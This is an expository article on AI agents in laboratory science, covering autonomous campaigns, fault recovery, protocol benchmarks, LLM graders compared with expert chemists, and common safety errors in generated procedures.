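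Two wells showed no internal-standard peak and gave no usable data. The agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. It injected one again without success, which is unsurprising if the sample never reached the well. The other held the highest dose of Oxone, one of three oxidants with middling results. That well would have needed about 12 times as much product as the other Oxone wells to match permanganate, so losing it probably didn't change which oxidant performed best.

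The researcher asked the agent to measure every well, so the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent is good at choosing what to measure. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated instrument that returned the stored file for whichever well the agent selected. They ran 23 campaigns with Claude Opus 5, each with a limit of between 1 and 28 injections. The agent never identified the best well with one or two injections, succeeded in two out of three campaigns with four, and always succeeded with eight or more. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average.

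Random order is a very weak baseline here. The plate had one oxidant per row, with doses increasing across the columns, and the best well was at the highest dose. Testing every oxidant at its highest dose first would have reached that well within six injections. This rule benefits from hindsight, but a chemist could easily have chosen it in advance. Liu and colleagues leave comparisons with fixed schedules and Bayesian optimization to future work.

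The limit also affected how the agent searched. In the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st injection.

### A running copy of the bench

The Toronto checks covered access to one instrument. A liquid handler needs more checks, because a valid command can still drive a pipette into a plate or draw air from an empty well. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (16 October 2026) introduced VERID, a framework Google built to prevent such mistakes. VERID is part of a project in which agents design molecules that bind to proteins and test them in a closed loop.

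Zhang Mengran (张梦然, 2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports that VERID maintains a digital twin of the bench and updates it as work proceeds. It tracks the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the remaining pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks for collisions, empty wells and unsuitable containers. Before changing the plan in response to results, the agent has to check the equipment and samples again. VERID also saves video and a log of each action so researchers can look for the cause of a problem.

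If the record shows 30 microliters in a well, software can easily block a command to draw 50. But the record can become inaccurate. If a partly blocked tip draws 10 microliters instead of 20, the well will hold more than the record shows and the destination will hold less, and the record will stay wrong unless a sensor or camera reveals the difference.

A system can carry out every movement correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In a search for molecules that bind myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, the system identified one molecule as an improvement, but controls showed that it didn't bind myoglobin specifically. A typical control is to repeat the test without the target protein. If the signal is equally strong, the molecule is sticking to something else. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

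This is a good argument for requiring controls in every round, instead of letting an agent decide whether to run them after it has found an apparent hit. Google describes VERID as a research prototype, and people still review the designs, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

### Planted faults and a laser that loses its frequency

In a pilot of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a common interface for laboratory devices, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults in a setup with a liquid handler, a robot arm, a plate reader and cameras. The faults were a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts, the system blocked all six before any device moved.

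All six faults existed before the run started, so a check of the equipment could find them. The test didn't cover faults that arise during a run, such as a plate slipping halfway through a transfer. Carnegie Mellon's agent recovered from one problem that appeared only in the data. The highest concentration in a dose-response experiment saturated the measurement, so the fitted curve was poor. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the experiment again without help.

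The laboratory automation company Automata (2026) demonstrated recovery from a plate left in the wrong slot. Its scheduling software, LINQ, detected that something was out of place and requested a diagnosis and a fix from Claude. LINQ then assessed the fix and replanned the run. Claude's task was fairly easy because it did not have to detect the fault.

QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used the standard to recover a laser that must stay at a precise frequency. Vibration or a blocked beam can knock the laser off that frequency, and it may then settle at a wrong one where it looks stable. In QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the recovery program reports success only if one signal shows that the laser is stable and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength.

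The program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took up to about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. The program did not report success in any of the five failed trials. It also recovered the laser all 43 times the frequency jumped spontaneously during the pilot.

The success rate of QuEra's earlier, hand-written program is less certain. noze reports 58%, with about 150 seconds per attempt, but QuEra's own post gives no figure. QuEra says the program took two to three weeks to write, while noze says it took several months.

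Claude developed the recovery program by testing ideas on the real laser, but the finished program follows fixed rules, and no language model was running during the 700 trials. The 99.3% result is therefore strong evidence that an agent can write reliable recovery software for known disturbances when it can practice on the hardware. It provides little evidence of how well the agent would diagnose a new fault during a run.

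### Guessing a physical cause

Diagnosing a new fault is difficult because the agent has to infer a physical cause from error messages, logs and images. QuEra's laser expert stopped Claude more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. According to noze, Claude couldn't diagnose hardware faults, and it paused some experiments overnight to wait for permission to take only slightly risky steps.

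At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude was automating a test that measures the protein in a sample. Protein solutions foam easily, and bubbles disturb both the pipetting and the sensors that detect liquid. Anthropic reports that Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs.

According to noze, Claude first retried the same well with different settings, which made the problem worse by stirring the liquid and producing more bubbles. Retrying with different settings is usually harmless when debugging code, because a failed attempt leaves the program unchanged, but each attempt on a foaming sample changes what the agent is trying to measure.

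Once the researchers explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well, mixed less, and followed their advice for the rest of the run. The team also saved the lesson as reusable instructions. Claude had already recovered from failed tip pickups and liquid-detection errors without help. For physical faults it can't handle alone, a harness could reduce the damage by limiting retries in the same well and then requiring a fresh sample.

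Better sensors can make faults easier to diagnose. In another pilot, at Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube. The system searched for other connected equipment and suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge, which is a sensible way to remove bubbles. It had direct evidence of the problem, while Claude at Genentech had to infer the cause from an error.

Logs can help too, but they often fit more than one explanation. R&D World reports a demonstration by Tecan, a maker of liquid handlers, in which an agent investigated a 34% rise in liquid-detection errors. It found an error rate of 82% above 24 °C and 7% below 22 °C. The article also describes a possible next version that would use cameras and might notice that the lighting had changed. If afternoon sun both warms the room and shines on the instrument, either the heat or the light could be disturbing the sensor,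 and cooling the room would help only if heat is a cause. Closing the blinds while keeping the temperature the same could show whether light is responsible.

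## Writing and troubleshooting wet-lab protocols

Many laboratory benches have no cameras or machine logs that an agent could read. When an experiment fails there, a scientist has to describe the failure to a model, which troubleshoots from that description and the written protocol. Most tests of this skill come from biology, where researchers publish many protocols for wet-lab work, the hands-on handling of liquids, cells and DNA.

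### One failed experiment as a test question

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA. The scientist mixes the DNA with a copying enzyme, the building blocks of new DNA, and primers, which are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. A machine then heats and cools the mixture for about 30 cycles. In each cycle, the two DNA strands separate, the primers attach, and the enzyme copies each strand. The scientist checks the result on a gel, where DNA of a given length shows up as a band.

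Suppose the target is 3,000 bases long and the protocol allows 15 seconds for copying. A common enzyme, Taq, copies about 1,000 bases a minute, so it needs about three minutes, and no band appears. A test could use this failure in several ways:

| Type of test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | The protocol, the missing band and some possible changes | Picking the longer copying time |
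| Ordering | The steps in random order | Restoring the original order |
| Error finding | One step and its neighbours | Saying whether the step is right |
| Writing | The goal of copying this stretch of DNA | A protocol that matches a reference or meets a grader's criteria |
| Open-ended diagnosis | The protocol and the missing band | Naming the copying time without any options |

In the multiple-choice, error-finding and diagnosis versions, the mistake is in the text given to the model. In the lab, the protocol may be correct and a PCR may fail because someone forgot the enzyme, but the user tells the model only that the PCR didn't work.

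An expert would first ask what the controls showed. A positive control is a reaction that has worked before, run alongside the sample. The gel should also have a ladder, a mixture of DNA pieces of known lengths.

| Ladder | Positive control | Sample | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bands | No band | No band | The gel or its stain, since the reaction may have worked |
| Bands | No band | No band | The shared ingredients or the machine's settings |
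| Bands | Band | No band | The sample's DNA, its primers, or settings that don't suit this target |

The copying time could produce either of the last two rows. A control with a 200-base target needs only about 12 seconds, so it would still work, but a control with a target as long as the sample's would fail too. The expert would also ask how long the control's target is. If the control worked, a good next step is to add a little of the sample to it. If it then stops working, something in the sample is probably blocking the enzyme. If nobody ran a control, the best advice is to repeat the experiment with one. A test that accepts only one diagnosis in one message can't give credit for any of these questions.

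### From pseudocode to multiple choice

Written protocols are hard to grade automatically. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *BioPlanner* that a tiny change can alter the outcome, and that a correct description of the same technique can take one line or several paragraphs. They had GPT-4 turn 100 published protocols into pseudocode, using a list of functions that it wrote for each protocol. A scientist checked the results line by line, and 59 needed no edits.

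The models had to choose the function for the next step from a list. GPT-4 chose correctly 70.6% of the time when the list kept its original order, but 57.0% when the researchers shuffled it. GPT-3.5 fell from 65% to 36.1%. The original order usually followed the protocol, so some of the higher scores came from the order of the list rather than knowledge of the procedure. The researchers also ran one generated protocol successfully in their own laboratory.

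LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of multiple-choice biology tests, includes ProtocolQA, whose questions present a protocol with a deliberate mistake. Models did very poorly on these questions at first, but in October 2025 Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* reported a score of 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.74 for Sonnet 4 and a human baseline of 0.79.

The lead of four percentage points over people is small. It would amount to about four questions on the set of 108 LAB-Bench protocol questions that a later study used. The format also helps the model, because each question makes clear that something went wrong and lists possible answers. The score doesn't measure whether the model would notice a problem unprompted, ask for a missing control or help someone whose technique is at fault.

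### Newer protocol benchmarks

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) built several kinds of question from nearly 27,000 protocols and tested ten models that are now old. The best scores varied a lot by task.

| Task | Best score | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a missing detail, such as a waiting time | 70% correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Put the steps in order | 52% exactly right | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
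| Judge whether a step contains an error | 65% correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Write a protocol | 43% of the reference steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The ordering score understates how well the models did. If a model swaps two neighbouring steps out of four, the answer counts as wrong even though five of the six pairs are in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 90% of pairs right, although a single swap can ruin an experiment.

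The error scores overstate some models' ability to find errors. About half of the steps contained an error, so a model could score about 50% by never reporting one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 56%, and it was right 80% of the time when it flagged a step, but it found only 16% of the errors. Liu and colleagues also asked models to explain their answers. Even the best model's explanations matched the real error only 45% of the time, so a scientist who gets a correct warning may still fix the wrong thing.

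For the writing task, software counted a reference step as present if the model had written a step with a similar embedding. This should catch missing steps fairly well, but it probably catches wrong numbers less well, since "heat to 95 °C" and "heat to 59 °C" are nearly the same sentence. It can also penalize a valid protocol that uses a different method.

Letting an agent search the protocol collection raised the share of reference steps from 43% to 62%. On the LAB-Bench questions, which come from outside the collection, the same kind of search raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%. Much of the larger gain may therefore depend on having very similar protocols to consult.

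*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) argues that most protocol-writing tests only ask a model to restate an existing protocol. The tests of 2026 are closer to real requests. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has 125 protocol questions with no answer options. The protocols are longer, some come as PDF files, and the model has to name the one mistake that explains a failed result. Across the task types that both benchmarks cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2.

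*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols for their own experiments. In each task, a model has to help with such a change, including its effects on later steps. A language model graded the answers against weighted criteria, giving full, partial or no credit for each. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

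The models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse at judging which cause was most likely or which approach an expert would prefer, and these judgments make up much of troubleshooting.

It is hard to judge from the scores how useful the models are, because no scientists took the test and Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks. The models could search the web, but they also couldn't ask the user questions. Only one of the 149 tasks concerns chemical synthesis or conjugation, which further limits what chemists can learn from the results.

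### GPT-5 and a cloning protocol

Cloning here means inserting a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. Scientists first join the pieces of DNA and then get the plasmid into the bacteria, a step called transformation. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio that tested whether GPT-5 could improve both steps. The experiments used a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein.

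GPT-5 proposed 44 joining procedures over five rounds and received the best results of each round before planning the next. It proposed 13 transformation procedures all at once. Scientists carried out the work and uploaded the data, but the prompts were fixed and nobody guided the model's proposals.

The best joining procedure produced 2.6 times as many correct clones as a standard commercial method, and the best transformation procedure produced 36 times as many. Together they gave a 79-fold improvement, somewhat less than the 94-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. These figures come from three independent experiments.

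Most of the gain came from the simpler change. GPT-5 suggested spinning the bacteria to the bottom of the tube, removing half the liquid and mixing them again before adding the DNA. Scientists usually avoid this because the cells are fragile, but these cells tolerated it.

The joining procedure was more original. It added two proteins that help matching DNA ends pair up, and OpenAI knows of no earlier method that used them together in this way. Performance fell when the scientists left out one protein or both, which is good evidence that the new temperatures weren't solely responsible for the improvement. But OpenAI doesn't expect the procedure to replace the standard method for most uses, because the standard method is simpler and more robust.

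The first round of measurements was less reliable than the final ones because the scientists tested each procedure only once. When they retested the top eight joining procedures, many showed smaller effects. This is normal, since the highest of 44 single measurements is probably high partly by chance. The repeats address this problem for the winning procedures. As with the Chan–Lam campaign, OpenAI reports no comparison with experienced scientists.

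### A cheaper way to make protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to make it cheaper. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5.

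Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier mixture. It also made 27% more protein per liter. The earlier mixture's yield came from another group's publication, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gap.

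People prepared and loaded the materials, wrote all the robot protocols and improved the process. After GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical wells varied by more than 40%, they changed several stock solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%. For the fourth round, they used a better cell extract and a new DNA template. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed measurements and the other group's paper.

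Performance then rose sharply, but too many things had changed to tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 deserves some credit for its chemistry, because it had suggested several of the paper's key ingredients before it had access to the paper.

Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanoliters to microliters, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose. This error rate reflects both the model and its checking software, which had already rejected some designs. To allow for rejections, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed.

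The improvement was also partly specific to the test protein. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a gel showed six of them and a separate test detected nine.

### A randomized trial with novices

Trained staff supported GPT-5 in both projects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could help people without such training. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

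Hong and colleagues designed the trial to study biosecurity risks. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to find out which materials they needed. The five tasks included measuring small volumes, keeping cells alive and assembling DNA. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
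| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The group with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

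That range includes both a modest harm and more than a doubling. The trial had little power to detect a difference in the main result because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what novices could do, but only weak evidence that they made no difference. It can't show how much today's models would help.

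### Why written scores and bench results diverge

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people find hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognizing healthy cells by eye. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how someone performs a technique by hand.

In the cloning project, a robot and human scientists each compared the standard method with an early GPT-5 version. The new version improved the result 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the people, but the robot's plates had only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the people's. Both used the same protocol, so the difference must lie in how they carried it out. OpenAI suggests that liquid handling, temperature control and the details of cell handling all need improvement.

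Tacit knowledge can't explain all of these results, though. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. Assembling DNA went much worse, and the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for it. People with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Better answers would have helped them choose the right materials. Better tools might have helped too, since Laurent and colleagues found that tools substantially raised models' scores on DNA sequence tasks.

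Models may also lack the observations they need to troubleshoot an experiment. A written question normally includes the facts needed to answer it, because its author knows the answer. A novice with a failed PCR may not mention the control because they don't know it matters. A photograph of the gel could supply some of the missing information, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

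Users also have to ask good questions and recognize bad answers. Experts write most benchmark questions in precise technical language, and they can challenge a doubtful answer, while novices may not notice that anything is wrong. In the trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. People with models became less confident that the models were helping between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

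The consequences of a wrong answer may matter just as much. In the Ginkgo project, a bad suggestion wasted a few wells out of thousands, and the measurements showed which suggestions worked. A novice who follows a bad suggestion may lose days and not know why. On BenchBench-Protocol, Claude Opus 5's score rises from 59% to about 75% if only the best of ten answers counts. An automated laboratory can find the best answer by testing all ten, but a novice has to choose one before starting.

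## Grading by expert chemists and by language models

Choosing one of ten protocols before running any of them requires grading them by reading, which is hard in chemistry. A problem rarely has a single right answer, so a grader can't simply compare a plan with a published one. Bad plans are also hard to spot, because a description of an impossible reaction can read just like one of a good reaction. An experiment would settle most doubts, but it may take days, and a failure can come from poor technique instead of a bad plan.

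Researchers therefore often ask chemists to read the plans. When there are too many to read, they use a language-model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

### ChemCrow's chemists and its GPT-4 judge

ChemCrow's developers used both expert chemists and a language model as graders and got very different results. In the journal version of their paper, Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, prompted to act as an expert chemist. Some tasks were to propose a synthesis of a known compound, such as aspirin or the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. Others were to propose a new molecule, or to explain why two palladium catalysts turn the same starting material into different products.

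Four expert chemists scored each answer on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how fully it completed the task. The developers shuffled the answers and had ChemCrow's rewritten in the style of an ordinary assistant to hide which system had written which. The chemists rated ChemCrow higher than plain GPT-4 on correctness and completion, especially on the harder tasks. They rated the two about equally on reasoning, which is unsurprising because ChemCrow also ran on GPT-4. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks such as making DEET or paracetamol.

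The journal version shows the average scores in a chart, while the first version, *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), gives them as numbers. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 out of 10 for accuracy and 9.62 for task completion, compared with 4.79 and 6.87 for GPT-4. That version had only 12 tasks, and the authors did the grading themselves. They acknowledged that this could introduce bias and called for an impartial team of chemists. Ramos and colleagues later quoted almost the same accuracy scores as the result of "human evaluation".

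The judge, EvaluatorGPT, was a separate GPT-4 session prompted to act as a teacher grading two students. It rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equally in the first version of the paper, and rated plain GPT-4 higher in the journal version. In an abstract from October 2023, Bran and colleagues wrote that the judge could not distinguish "clearly wrong GPT-4 completions" from ChemCrow's answers.

One task was to make Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed the standard one-step reaction of an amine with an isothiocyanate. GPT-4 proposed six steps, several of them to add or remove protecting groups, and the chemists found that its route didn't lead to the catalyst. One step was supposed to turn an amine into an isothiocyanate, but the nitrogen already carried two methyl groups, which left no room for the new bonds. According to Bran and colleagues, the judge still gave GPT-4 the higher grade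 and wrote that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

A judge that can't tell whether a nitrogen can react has to rely on more superficial signs, such as whether the plan discusses stereochemistry and protecting groups. When a person writes the plan, these terms are weak evidence that it is good, because people who use them usually know some chemistry. But a language model can use them in a plan that makes no sense, and a judge without the relevant knowledge will reward that plan for looking careful and complete. Here the judge and the writer also shared a base model, so they probably had the same gaps in knowledge.

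Bran and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can't reliably assess answers to a problem it doesn't understand well enough to answer itself. This is probably too strong as a general rule, because checking one step of a route is often easier than planning the whole route. The prompt may also have contributed to the grading errors, since it limited GPT-4 to considering the thought process and whether the answer addressed the task, while the chemists graded correctness directly. But a route that never reaches its target doesn't address the task, so GPT-4 should have marked it down even on those criteria.

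The judge could also make mistakes in grading an answer it was right to prefer. For atorvastatin, it gave ChemCrow's answer 9 out of 10 and GPT-4's answer 6. It didn't mention that ChemCrow's recipe called for 0.7 millimoles of the main ingredient, about 430 milligrams, while the cost estimate included only a 250-milligram pack. It criticized the answer only for lacking systematic names, although the answer gave one for the main ingredient and the task accepted SMILES instead.

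The chemists' results are good evidence that ChemCrow made fewer chemical errors than plain GPT-4 on these tasks. The gap in accuracy was large, and the errors in GPT-4's routes were objective. But 56 ratings from four people on 14 tasks are much less informative than ratings of 56 separate tasks. The developers also helped choose the tasks, and some of GPT-4's answers needed a lot of interpretation before the chemists could grade them.

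A single answer may not be typical of a system either. When the developers ran ChemCrow five times on the task about palladium catalysts, it reached a wrong conclusion twice. It had misread the string CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1 as a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond outside the ring, which the molecule does not have.

### Rubrics, reference answers and software checks

Newer evaluations depend less on what the judge knows. Some give the judge a reference answer to compare against, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Others use a rubric, a list of specific points that a good answer should make. A model that can't plan a synthesis may still be able to tell whether an answer explains the choice of catalyst. *Autorubric* (2026) tested rubric grading on 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, with 27 yes-or-no criteria in total.

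Software can grade the parts that have exact answers. In *ChemArgus* (2026), it first checks structures, SMILES strings, equations and calculated values, so two different SMILES strings for aspirin get the same mark. A judge then grades only the explanations and experimental reasoning, one rubric point at a time, and must give evidence for each verdict. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025) uses problems from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. Its judge awards partial credit where the official marking scheme gives none unless every part is right.

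OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, a more ambitious rubric-based test, on 16 December 2025 in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*. Its public set includes 60 open-ended research tasks, a third of them in chemistry. Scientists wrote the tasks to take at least three to five hours and gave each a 10-point rubric (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). At least two other experts reviewed each task. GPT-5 grades the answers, and 7 points counts as a success.

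One chemistry task is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules that absorb light strongly. An answer earns a full point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the nitrogen bridges at once, which gives chemists little control over those positions. It earns half a point for mentioning the method's limits without this detail.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each succeeded on 25% of the research tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on a separate set of short-answer olympiad problems. These scores are a year old. The team discarded or changed tasks on which OpenAI's own models did well, which biases the test against those models. However, GPT-5 graded its own answers, which could have raised its score.

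A rubric can also pass an answer that contains a serious error. If one point out of ten depended on correct quantities, the paracetamol plan with 1.44 grams of acetic anhydride instead of 2.45 grams could lose that point and still pass with a 9. A rubric may also give no points to a good approach that its author didn't foresee. The published examples of FrontierScience's chemistry tasks require an analysis of known chemistry, so a high score on them wouldn't show that a model can write a procedure that works.

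### How often graders agree

To find out whether a judge can replace a chemist, researchers have both grade the same answers. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Here are invented grades for 100 synthesis plans:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemist passes | 55 | 5 |
| Chemist fails | 15 | 25 |

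The chemist and the judge agree on 80 plans. The chemist passes 60% of the plans and the judge passes 70%. If their grades were unrelated, they would both pass 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the plans and both fail 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so they would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, for a kappa of 0.76.

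Kappa gives equal weight to both kinds of disagreement, but a laboratory may care more about plans that the judge passes and the chemist fails, because someone might run them. In the invented example, the judge passed 15 of the 40 plans that the chemist failed.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all plans get the same grade. Suppose the chemist and the judge both pass 85 plans, both fail 5, and disagree on 10, with each passing 5 that the other fails. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.88 for the same grades. Comparing a kappa from one study with a Gwet statistic from another therefore makes little sense.

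The closest comparison for chemistry comes from *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,180 multiple-choice questions about which part of a molecule causes an observed effect. Eight chemists and a GPT-5.2 judge rated 600 of the questions for four qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 0.913 among the chemists and 0.919 between the chemists and the judge, measured by AC2, the version of Gwet's agreement statistic for such scales.

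This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The judge had already accepted all 600 questions, and the chemists' average rating was 4.53, so there were few bad questions to disagree about. The chemists also rated 60 questions that the judge had rejected, and both gave these an average of 3.68. The equal averages are a good sign, but they don't show that the chemists and the judge gave low ratings to the same questions. More importantly, both were rating exam questions with answers from published papers, and a synthesis plan for a new molecule can't be checked against a published answer.

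*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents plan experiments, is closer to an agent's actual work. It measures agreement between graders by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank answers the same way and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On predictive reasoning, one of the qualities graded, the language model judge's correlations with two experts were 0.590 and 0.723 for individual answers, and the experts' correlation with each other was 0.651. After the researchers averaged each model's scores, the judge's correlations rose to 0.862 and 0.920, and the experts' to 0.940.

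Errors in individual grades partly cancel out when the grades are averaged, so the judge can be good enough to rank models even if many of its grades are inaccurate. But a chemist deciding whether to run a particular plan has to rely on a single grade.

Experts may disagree with each other a fair amount even when they use a rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning outside chemistry, the kappa between two experts was 0.589, and the kappa between the better language model judges and the experts was about 0.60. A judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other is a reasonable substitute for one more expert, but it isn't a check on mistakes that all of them would make. Experts can also disagree with the official answer. In ChemExplain, fewer than five of the eight chemists chose the official answer for 6% of the questions before they saw the supporting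 evidence.

Adding another automated judge may not help much, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges: Wrong in the Same Places* (2026) compares two kinds of judge on several datasets, including the student chemistry answers.

### From a model's grade to a replicated result

These forms of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
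| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge without a reference | The answer looks complete and relevant | Wrong chemistry in fluent text |
| Rubric | The answer makes the points that experts asked for | Errors and good ideas that the rubric doesn't cover |
| Expert reading | The plan is plausible to someone who knows the field | Unexpected reactions, and slips in the details |
| Bench result | The procedure gave the measured result in one laboratory | Luck, and conditions that nobody recorded |
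| Independent replication | Another laboratory can get the result from the written procedure | Whether it works for other molecules |

The outside chemists' reviews of the Chan–Lam preprint count as expert reading. The order also depends on the question and on how well someone did the work. A careful reading by three specialists may be more informative than one failed reaction, and software is better than any reader at checking arithmetic. In the supplement to the ChemCrow paper, for example, the procedure for Takemoto's catalyst lists 0.3 milliliters of a 1-mole-per-liter solution as 3 millimoles. That volume contains 0.3 millimoles, and a program that multiplied volume by concentration would have caught the tenfold error.

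When the robot tried to make the same catalyst, the product had a measured mass of 413.14, and the chemists had expected 413. This is much better evidence for ChemCrow's one-step plan than any grade, and it contradicts the judge's preference for GPT-4's route. But the mass alone doesn't show the yield or rule out that the product was the catalyst's mirror image.

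## Dangerous errors in generated procedures

The chemists who evaluated ChemCrow didn't score its answers for safety, and a synthesis plan can produce the right compound and still injure the person who follows it. Models can make the same mistakes as people, and introductory safety courses cover most of them.

| Type of error | Example | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompatible chemicals | Bleach comes into contact with an acid | Toxic chlorine gas |
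| Larger scale | A reaction that barely warms a vial moves to a large vessel | Heat or gas builds up faster than it can escape |
| Missing ventilation or protection | A step gives off vapor, but the procedure doesn't mention a fume hood | Someone breathes it in |
| Wrong concentration or order of addition | Someone pours water into concentrated acid instead of acid into water | The mixture boils and spatters |
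| Unsafe waste handling | Leftovers from two reactions go into one tightly closed bottle | They react and the bottle bursts |
| Unsafe movement | A robot arm reaches into a device with its door closed | Broken glass or a spill |

Scaling errors are the least obvious of these because every amount in the procedure can be a correct multiple of the original. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface area. If the reaction releases the same heat per milliliter in the same time, each square centimeter of wall has to carry away ten times as much heat.

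Explosives become more dangerous at larger scale because there is more material to explode. R&D World describes a 2010 accident at Texas Tech University, with no AI involved, in which a graduate student made about 100 times the laboratory's informal limit of an explosive compound. It detonated, and he lost three fingers and suffered permanent eye damage. The Chemical Safety Board found that the laboratory had no written policy on how much researchers could safely make, so an agent searching the laboratory's documents would not have found a limit.

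### Why omissions are hard to spot

A reader or a program can check a wrong temperature against a published one, but if a procedure omits the instruction to use a fume hood, the reader has to know that it should be there and notice that it isn't. Experienced chemists may be especially likely to miss this kind of error because they would use the hood anyway, so the procedure looks complete to them. They may then give it to a student who follows it literally.

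Robots follow instructions literally. The CLAIRify plan that cooled an empty vessel also left out "dropwise", and the verifier reported no errors. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, calls the difference between a valid command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

A harness can catch some omissions by requiring every protocol to include entries for ventilation, cooling, maximum quantity and waste, and rejecting any protocol that leaves one blank. The model may still enter a wrong answer, but a reviewer will have an entry to check. This method can't catch a missing precaution if the harness has no required entry for it.

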